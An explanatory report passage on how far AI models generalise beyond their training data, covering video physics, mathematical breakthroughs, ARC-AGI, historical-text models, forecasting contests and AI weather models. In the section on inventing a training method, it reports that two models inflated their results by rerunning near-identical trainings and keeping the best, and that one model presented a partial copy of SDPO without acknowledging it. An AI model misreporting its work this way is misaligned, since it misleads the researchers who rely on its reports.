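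The study also shows why a wrong video doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule. A pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. Five of the six pretrained models reproduced this effect when given two seconds of motion, although it accounted for less than 1% of the squared movement in the training videos. But one of those five, Hunyuan, couldn't start a swing from a still picture. Given a single frame of a lamp released at 60°, it left the lamp hanging motionless. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) similarly reports that the internal activity of video diffusion models contains a clear signal of whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the videos they generate break the same laws.

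Given these results, we can't assume that the findings of Kang and colleagues hold for large pretrained models. But the results are not yet good evidence of extrapolation. A pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, so the new lamps' periods were only 7% to 8% outside the training range, whereas Li, Liu and colleagues tested balls 50% faster than any in training. The pretraining videos also probably included lamps, swings and pendulums of many lengths.

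Settling the question would require training a large model on broad data whose gaps are known exactly. A simulator with thousands of kinds of objects and motion could generate such data. In one training set, nothing would move faster than speed 4. In another, most objects would reach speed 8, but balls would never exceed 4. A model that correctly predicted balls moving faster than 4 only after training on the second set would be recombining familiar parts, while one that succeeded after training on the first would be extrapolating.

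The experimenters would also need to vary the size of the model and the variety of the data. If the models are learning the rule, their errors on fast balls should fall towards their errors on slow ones as size and variety increase. Training several copies with different random seeds would test whether the data fit more than one rule. If they do, copies that agree below speed 4 should disagree above it, and training them on a few videos of fast balls should be enough to make them agree.

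## Language models on problems unlike their training data

Large language models are trained on far broader data than the networks in those simulated worlds, so they are the best place to look for evidence that scale and variety help a model handle situations unlike its training data. Outsiders can't list everything in that data, so researchers test the models on familiar problems with a detail changed, or on problems that nobody has solved.

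### Altered versions of familiar problems

Early results were discouraging. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. The models of the time scored lower when only the numbers changed, and much lower when the problem included a sentence that didn't affect the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) examined chain-of-thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment where they controlled all the data. The models' reasoning broke down when a task's type, length or format differed from the training examples. As with Kang and colleagues' video models, the result may not hold for models with broader training.

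The best recent models have largely overcome the weakness that *GSM-Symbolic* found. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on 136 groups of four simple questions. The questions in each group need the same skill but differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. On the mathematical and symbolic groups, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 98% chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, compared with 30% for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model.

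Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% by the same measure with a high reasoning setting and 55.1% with a low one. Chain-of-thought reasoning, which was brittle in narrowly trained models, therefore made this broadly trained model much more reliable on altered questions.

### A better arrangement of points

An unsolved problem is a harder test, because the training data is very unlikely to contain its solution. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had settled a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946, which is how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface.

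Points in a square grid can form many pairs at distance 1. On a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edges has 12 others at distance 5. Four lie along the grid lines, such as the one 5 steps to the right, and eight lie at an angle, such as the one 3 steps right and 4 up. If we shrink the grid until 5 becomes 1, n points have nearly 6n pairs at distance 1, since each pair uses two points. Some other distances give more pairs. For example, each point away from the edges has 32 others at distance √1,105, because 1,105 is the sum of two squares in four different ways. But longer distances need larger grids, and the number of points at the chosen distance from each point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

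The model proved that some arrangements do. For some constant c greater than zero, and for arbitrarily large n, there are arrangements with at least

$$n^{1+c}$$

pairs at distance 1. BestHub's *AI Cracks 80-Year-Old Erdős Unit Distance Problem* gives c as about 0.014. At that rate, the guaranteed number of partners per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. That is a tiny advantage, but any c above zero refutes the conjecture.

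The new idea was to get the points from different number systems. A grid point with coordinates a and b can stand for the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1, as (3 + 4i)/5 does. The proof replaces this number system with richer ones that contain many more numbers of absolute value 1, and turns those numbers into points on the plane. It needs an infinite series of such systems, and a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s guarantees that one exists.

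The nine mathematicians who verified and simplified the proof (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) trace its crucial ideas to earlier work in number theory, "at least in retrospect". In this report's terms, the proof is therefore largely a recombination of ideas that had been in print for years but that nobody had used to solve this problem. Daniel Litt, one of the nine, wrote that the proof was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that was exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

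Developers typically train such models on text and then reward them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. The training therefore probably included the number theory and a lot of practice at finding proofs. The search can also be enormous. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Live Science reported in September 2026 that some 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about a century of work for a single agent.

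### A counterexample that is easy to check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn n numbers into n others. One example turns x and y into x + y² and y. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map expands or shrinks a tiny region around each point. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and we can undo the map by subtracting the square of the second output from the first. The conjecture, as Terence Tao (2026) states it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its determinant is a nonzero constant. Such a determinant ensures that nearby inputs have different outputs, but two distant inputs might still share an output.

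In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that refutes the Jacobian conjecture. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Checking such a map takes only routine algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) contains a computer-checked verification dated the day of the announcement.

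Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* prints the map with code for checking it. The map begins with (1 + xy)³z, which has degree 7. Three polynomials of degree up to 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3³⁶⁰ possible maps, or more than 10¹⁷¹, which is too many to check one by one. Fable and the people working with it must have had good ideas about where to look.

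### Finding an answer and predicting one

Mathematicians can discard a thousand failed proofs and keep the one that works, but a person who asks a model what a new policy would do has no such test. Suppose each attempt has probability p of being right, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of k attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being right, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 attempts is right, and a proof checker can pick it out. Without a checker, any single answer is still 99% likely to be wrong, and making more attempts doesn't show which one to believe. Choosing the most common answer may not help, because only about five of the 500 would be right and a particular wrong answer could easily appear more often.

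A checker also has to be very accurate. If it accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones, it will accept about five right answers and five wrong ones from the 500 attempts, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time.

Attempts by the same model may not be independent. A model could average a 1% success rate because it always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the other 99. In that case, 500 attempts at each problem would solve no more problems than one attempt at each.

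The mathematical results were still more than luck. Choosing maps at random would not have found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in any realistic number of attempts. Success after thousands of attempts suggests that each attempt had at least roughly a one-in-thousands chance, which takes considerable skill. This is good evidence that models can produce useful ideas about unsolved problems, but much weaker evidence that their first answer to an unfamiliar question will be right.

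### Puzzles and games that provide feedback

In the ARC-AGI tests, a solver can partly check a guess before relying on it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that ran without internet access. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately wrote and tested programs to solve each puzzle. For ARC-AGI-3, agents tested guesses about the rules by making a few moves at a time, and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. The system scored 87% and 76% on the two public leaderboards, and Frieder did not train it on the test games.

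A program can reproduce all of a puzzle's examples and still be wrong, just as two rules fitted the rolling ball. But the designers choose examples that make one rule seem natural to people, so high scores suggest that the systems' inductive bias has come to resemble a human one, at least for coloured grids.

Other models' ARC-AGI-3 scores, like GPT-6 Astra's, depended heavily on the surrounding software. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% when the software preserved its reasoning and 70.3% with the standard software. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, but at first scored so low on these games that its developers were puzzled. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model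 did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. A low score on an unfamiliar task can therefore reflect the test's software as much as the model's ability to generalise.

Scale and broad data explain only some of the progress on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Frieder started from a model with more than 2,000 times as many parameters, which suggests that size and broad training help a lot. But the small model still scored higher than the 24% that won the 2025 competition, which used a private set of puzzles.

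### Inventing a training method

Machine learning research also provides feedback, but random variation makes that feedback less reliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

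GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After the researchers adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% of SDPO's gain, according to Owen's full report (2026), which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, and their records include the observation that this would inflate their scores. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost 1.9 points above the method's true average. Random variation makes the score an unreliable test of whether a method works, and a longer search is more likely to pick a lucky result.

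Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper also fell short of the original result, so the task's unfamiliarity probably doesn't fully explain the failure. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. The test covers only one invention and doesn't separate having an idea from making it work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also distinguishes open-ended research from tasks where success is easy to verify, on which agents make progress. In its two case studies, agents worked on researchers' unpublished questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected the results.

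### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

People who rely on a model's predictions need it to be right nearly every time, even when a question has an unusual detail. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They had an average 86% chance of answering all four versions of a question correctly four times each.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be 61%. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Averaged over the 18 models tested, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Asking such a question again would produce the same kind of failure, and the repetition could make a wrong answer look trustworthy.

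A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others, so it usually had the skill the question required. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions had 11 wrong answers in total. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

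The exam tests reliability more directly than novelty. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. In about 8%, the model answered a familiar question instead of the one it was given, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. Chollet's question about steel and feathers caused the same error in 2022. People also made mistakes, with individuals working without tools answering 91% of the original questions correctly.

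### What each view explains

Sutskever's argument from compression fits the mathematics best, since it implies that models can sometimes surpass their training data. The narrow failures are harder for it to explain, because a model that had learned a general rule should not fail when one detail changes. Defenders can reasonably answer that today's models are still far from the ideal compressor, as Sutskever has acknowledged. But someone deciding whether to trust a prediction has to use today's models.

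The view that models match new cases to familiar ones explains the errors on altered riddles and the failures of narrowly trained models. It doesn't easily explain the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had no published precedent to match. To extend the view, models might match small steps of an argument, much as Kamb and Ganguli's image generators match patches, while a checker removes the combinations that don't work. This plausibly explains the unit distance proof, but it would also mean that recombination can solve problems that experts couldn't solve for decades, which is much of what the optimists claimed.

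Success in mathematics barely affects the view that data don't determine behaviour outside the situations they cover. The definitions in the Jacobian conjecture were enough to settle whether it was true, so a model could find the answer by reasoning alone, but reasoning could not tell apart the three hospitals with identical records. The view is harder to reconcile with models from different companies failing on the same question, since it suggests that separately trained models should differ where the data don't settle the answer. These models may share an inductive bias because the companies use similar designs and much of the same text. Questions about future events are more like the hospital case than the mathematical one, because the answer often depends on facts that nobody has recorded yet.

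## Predicting events and discoveries after the training data end

Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Later events make good tests because the data can't include them, but some resemble the data much less than others. Next month's Wikipedia traffic may look a lot like last month's, which may be why pretrained models predicted it well in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's tests. Text from before 1931 is much less useful for predicting the atomic bomb.

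Researchers can ask a current model to predict events in the coming months and wait to see what happens. They can also train a new model only on old text and ask it what happened next, which lets them check its predictions immediately against decades of known outcomes.

### How surprising was the twentieth century?

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text came from sources such as books, newspapers, patents and court cases. The researchers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature called "On This Day" and measured the model's surprise at each one. Surprise here means only that the model gave the text a low probability, q:

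$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{-\log_2 q(\text{text})}{\text{number of bytes in the text}}$$

In bits per byte, the numerator is the compressed size of the text, as in Sutskever's argument. An ordinary English letter takes one byte, so at 1 bit per byte a 100-letter description has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. At 1.1 bits per byte, the probability is 2⁻¹¹⁰, about a thousand times lower.

talkie's surprise rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. It would be easy to read this as a measure of how far ahead the model can see, but the score depends on the words as well as the events. A sentence about the first satellite would get a low probability because of the name "Sputnik", even from a model that gave spaceflight a good chance. Nor does the levelling off mean that the 1990s were as foreseeable as the 1960s. A model that knows nothing relevant can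 still predict grammar and common phrases, and those change slowly.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. The test used descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. On the same descriptions, the surprise of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed flat or fell slightly for recent events. So the rise in the historical models' surprise doesn't come from descriptions of later events being less predictable in general. The rise begins shortly before each model's cutoff, probably because people write about an event for decades and the training data include only the first few years of that writing.

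Luo and colleagues also showed that prose style affects test scores. When they removed the questions that needed modern knowledge from a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense, TypewriterLM's score barely changed. When they rewrote the remaining questions in the style of the 1800s, its score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%.

The surprise curves are good evidence that the cutoffs mostly work, but weak evidence about whether the models can predict later events. A better test would compare a model's surprise at a true description and at a false one in nearly the same words. If the US Senate ratified a treaty, for example, the false description would have the Senate rejecting it. Most of the effect of vocabulary would then cancel out.

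### Leaks from the future

Collections of old documents often contain newer text. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction. Levine and colleagues used software to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie can still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his first term. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

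These leaks make the surprise curve harder to interpret. The curve rises most about twenty years after the cutoff, perhaps because the world of the 1930s still resembled the training data, or perhaps because leaked text made the Depression and the war look more predictable than they were.

Luo and colleagues tried to measure leakage directly by asking models about 1,744 events. To pass their strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information beyond the question. One version of TypewriterLM passed for 0.1% of the events after its cutoff, or about one event out of 1,168. This rate may understate leakage, because the same version passed for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, which it should have been able to answer questions about. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, one detected leak would suggest about 16 in the training data. talkie passed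 for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none after it, even though its developers had already found leaks.

The researchers traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library catalogues, which may date a journal by the year the series began. Later volumes of old journals had so passed the filter, including ones that mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

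A model can also pick up modern ideas when its developers train it to hold a conversation. talkie's developers had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to the period. Luo and colleagues were stricter, training TypewriterLM only on answers made of words from an old source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the".

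### Learning Python in 1930

A historical model can also attempt tasks that its training data could not have described. Levine and colleagues used a standard test of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, to evaluate a series of models trained on pre-1931 text. The prompt included a few working programs as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, and the share grew slowly with model size.

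All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the line contains only a few arithmetic signs, and a program that copied the line and changed one sign at random would probably succeed within 100 attempts. The improvement with size is more interesting, because random edits would not explain it.

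Historical models also have flawed training text, because software transcribed much of it from scanned pages, often badly. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A historical model's failure may therefore reflect bad transcriptions more than a limit on generalisation.

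### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Current models can't take this test, because their training data contain the answer. Hiding names in the prompt doesn't always fix this. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model was given pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, and had to choose the one that reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when the prompt named the theories. With every name replaced, it was right in 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The exception was relativity, which the model always got right because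 it could recognise the formula even with the symbols renamed.

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at formal proof, but lack a way to invent new explanations. Zahavy uses general relativity as a counterexample to the idea that creativity is a kind of data compression, because Einstein had few observations to compress.

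Mercury's orbit supports this objection. It turned by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A short note giving that correction would have compressed the astronomical records about as well as a new theory of space and time, and in far fewer symbols. But Einstein also had to resolve a contradiction. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity allows no signal to travel faster than light. Working out what follows from a contradiction is closer to mathematics, where AI models have since solved famous open problems. Zahavy's argument therefore seems too strong as a claim about what models can never do, though none of those problems required a new theory of the physical world.

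Michael Hla attempted a version of the test by training GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on text from before 1900 and showing it the observations behind relativity and quantum theory. Its answers are hard to interpret. According to Luo and colleagues, it was trained to follow instructions using answers that modern language models had written freely, so a promising idea could come from those models. It also recalled only 5.6% of events before its own cutoff, so a failure might show only that the model is weak. The choice of observations also gives the model a hint, because physicists in 1900 did not know which of their puzzling measurements would matter.

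*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from an earlier theorem about why language models state falsehoods. Under that theorem's assumptions, no learning method can make discoveries, because the true statements missing from the data have essentially no probability. The paper instead makes the more realistic assumption that the data make a small "frontier" of conjectures more plausible than the rest without settling which are true. A model can make discoveries within this frontier, but the paper proves a limit on how many it can make relative to its false claims. For example, if the data make ten rival theories equally plausible and only one is right, a model that picks among them will be wrong nine times in ten, and someone has to run experiments to find the right one.

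### Forecasting with the news

Forecasting contests test current models on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie.

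| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Combining more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

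The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, in another contest, several AI systems were statistically level in July 2026 with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. The comparison relies on a statistical estimate of how superforecasters would do now, because the institute last collected their predictions in 2024.

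These impressive results come from systems that can look things up. Cassi AI's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date information and combines the forecasts of several models. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that a company will apply to sell shares to the public by March, then finds a report that the company has hired banks to prepare the sale. If such reports are nine times as common for companies that go on to apply as for those that don't, the chance rises to 50%.

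A model that reads that a company has hired banks, and then predicts that it will sell shares, is updating on new information. The company and the date are new, but the model could have learned the link between hiring banks and selling shares from many past cases. A frozen model, with no access to anything after its cutoff, has to extrapolate instead. The two tasks are nearly the same for an event the day after the cutoff, but for an event twenty years later, the frozen model lacks all the news in between.

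A good contest score therefore shows that a system can combine current evidence with what it learned in training, which is probably most of what people want from a forecaster. The score is much weaker evidence that the system could predict the effects of a policy nobody has tried, because there would be no news about those effects to read.

### Forecasting scientific advances

AI models did much worse in a study of scientific forecasting, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 into 17,429 questions. They tested six models, mainly on advances after each model's training cutoff.

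The models were good at choosing which of four methods would lead to an advance. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether a particular result would appear by a certain date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models were also overconfident on these questions. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 16 to 31 percentage points. When asked to propose a method, they gave plausible answers that seldom matched what the scientists had done. GPT-5.4's proposals matched best, scoring 3.3 out of 10.

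The poor scores on yes-or-no questions may have little to do with predicting beyond the training data, because GPT-5.4 scored about the same on advances before its cutoff (50.3%) as on those after it (49.1%). Some questions may also be flawed, because the researchers altered real findings to create cases where the answer was "no". One study found that certain drugs prolonged pain relief in mice, and the altered question asked whether a method would show the drugs' chemical effect without prolonging pain relief. The study's result doesn't rule out another laboratory finding this.

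All six models also tended to predict that advances would come later than they did, by a median of 4 to 26 months. Part of this error may come from the design of the test, which includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, though Wu and colleagues treat it as a systematic bias. Suppose a model correctly predicts that half of a group of projects will succeed by March 2026 and the other half by 2028, but can't identify which projects are in each half. The test leaves out the slow half, so the model's dates will look too late on average. A question about a computer-use benchmark avoids some of this problem, because the researchers wrote it before anyone knew the answer. The models all gave dates later than May 2026, when the record passed 83%, but this is only one question.

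Searching material from before its cutoff raised GPT-5.4's score for dates by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrestricted search raised it by another 0.44. Wu and colleagues call the 0.44 a forecasting gap, but no forecaster could match a search that can find the published result.

A comparison with people gives better evidence that the questions were partly answerable. On yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, people answered 73% correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly, given the same background material. Many of the events had already happened when people answered. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but half-remembered news may still explain some of their advantage. GPT-4o was also an old model, and even GPT-5.4, the newest in the study, is several versions behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

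The study and the contests differ in subject, age of the models and access to news, and any of these differences could contribute to the gap between their results. Running the contest bots on the scientific questions, with search limited to material from before each event, would separate some of these causes.

### What a larger historical model could show

Levine and colleagues planned to release a model in summer 2026 that would be about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In mid-September their website still listed it as planned, and they do not seem to have released it since. *Chronologic* (September 2026), a test of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-parameter talkie. Talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern model.

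If good prediction requires learning what produced the data, larger historical models should be better at telling true accounts of later events from false ones, even when the events have no precedent. A model that derived general relativity from text up to 1911 would be the most striking support for this view, provided that nobody could find a leak of later knowledge. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that failure under controlled conditions would also be informative, and suggests running similar tests in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Failure would be more informative if the model knew the physics of its day as well as a good student did, but talkie is far from that level.

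If models mainly match new cases to familiar ones, larger models should get better at predicting events with precedents, such as another election or bank failure, and stay near chance on the rest. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, cites a 2021 finding that language models perform worse on text from after their training period and that making them larger does not fix this by itself. But the models of 2021 were much weaker than today's, and models can predict later text less well because of new vocabulary as well as new events.

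Training data may not determine how a model behaves in situations unlike those data. Testing this would require several large models trained on the same pre-1930 text with different random seeds. If the 1950s are such a case, models that predict the text equally well should give different accounts of that decade, and giving them a few facts from 1935 should make the accounts more similar. The models could disagree even if they had learned well, because much about the 1950s may have been undecided in 1930.

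The supply of old text limits how strong these models can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. That model is far weaker than the ones that have solved open problems in mathematics. The forecasts are also hard to evaluate, because a forecast for 1950 can be checked against only one outcome, whereas weather forecasters can check their predictions against a new outcome every day.

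## Forecasting weather more extreme than the record

Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, and each year some places have hotter, colder or windier weather than any previously measured there. A physics-based model calculates the weather from equations for the motion of air, which also apply to record-breaking weather. An AI weather model instead learns from past weather. AI models are now more accurate on average than the best physics-based ones, but that average barely reflects how well they forecast records, and failing to predict a record can lead to deaths.

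### One step at a time

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model to estimate temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities on a grid with points up to 28 kilometres apart. An AI model takes the state of the atmosphere on this grid and typically predicts the state six hours later. The prediction then becomes the next input, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps.

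FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather each produce a single forecast. Developers usually train such models to minimise squared error, so when several futures are possible, the models predict something close to the average. Suppose a storm with winds of 60 metres per second is equally likely to hit either of two islands and will leave the other calm. The average forecast gives both islands winds of 30 metres per second, which neither will have.

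A generative model draws samples instead. Google DeepMind's GenCast is a diffusion model that generates one possible next state from the two latest states. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, write the probability of a whole sequence of states as

$$p(X^1,\dots,X^T\mid X^0,X^{-1})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(X^t\mid X^{t-1},X^{t-2})$$

where $X^0$ and $X^{-1}$ are the two starting states. Repeating the process from the same start gives an ensemble forecast. In each sample the storm hits one island at full strength, and the share of samples in which it hits a particular island is that island's forecast probability. Alet and colleagues introduced the method behind GenCast's successor, WeatherNext 2, which gets its variety by randomly adjusting the network itself. It needs only one pass through the network per step, so it produces a forecast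 eight times faster than GenCast.

### Training without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation by controlling what a model had seen. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed. The researchers prepared five training sets from ERA5 and trained five copies of FourCastNet on each, making 25 models:

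- The full set covered 1979 to 2015.
- A second set left out every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above.
- A control set was just as small but kept the strong storms.
- The last two sets left out strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

The test covered 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. Models trained on the full or control set predicted the storms' development fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. Models trained without any strong tropical storms predicted the first day of strengthening, then their forecasts levelled off at around 980 hectopascals. When a forecast started from an already strong storm, these models predicted that it would weaken.

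Nothing in these forecasts showed that they were wrong, so a forecaster who relied on them would have prepared for a Category 3 storm. The deprived models predicted the storms' paths about as well as the other models did. They were also just as good at ordinary weather, so the usual average scores would not have revealed the problem.

The deprived models' training data included pressures this low, but only in storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses. Having such low pressures somewhere in the training data was therefore not enough for the models to forecast them in tropical cyclones.

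Models trained on strong tropical storms in another ocean did much better. They predicted that storms in the unfamiliar region would strengthen, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong storms there did about as well as those trained on all the data. FourCastNet could therefore recombine to some extent, by predicting strong storms in a new ocean, but failed to extrapolate to storms stronger than any in its training data for the tropics, much like Kang and colleagues' video models.

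FourCastNet's successes may not show that it learned the physics of storms. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward force from a cyclone's low central pressure should nearly balance the outward forces on the circling wind. Even the fully trained models violated this balance within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre. They outperformed the deprived models apparently because their training data included storms of similar strength.

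### Records in 2020

FourCastNet is an early model, and retraining a newer one many times would be expensive. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, instead tested existing models on real records. They counted a record whenever a place was hotter, colder or windier than it had been in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. (A single heatwave can set records at many neighbouring grid points, so these are far from independent events.)

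Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all the weather of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues say the AI models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in training, which would make them resemble the rule min(speed, 4) × time for the rolling ball.

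### Choosing cases by their outcome

Testing a forecast only on days that turned out to be extreme can mislead, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicted a heatwave every day would look excellent on such a test, because the test leaves out false alarms.

The same selection makes a perfect forecast of the average look bad. Suppose the temperature on certain days follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The best forecast of the average is 38°C every time.

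| Days included in the test | Average outcome | Best average forecast | Apparent shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.0°C | 38°C | 0.0°C |
| Above 40°C | 41.1°C | 38°C | 3.1°C |
| Above 42°C | 42.7°C | 38°C | 4.7°C |
| Above 44°C | 44.6°C | 38°C | 6.6°C |

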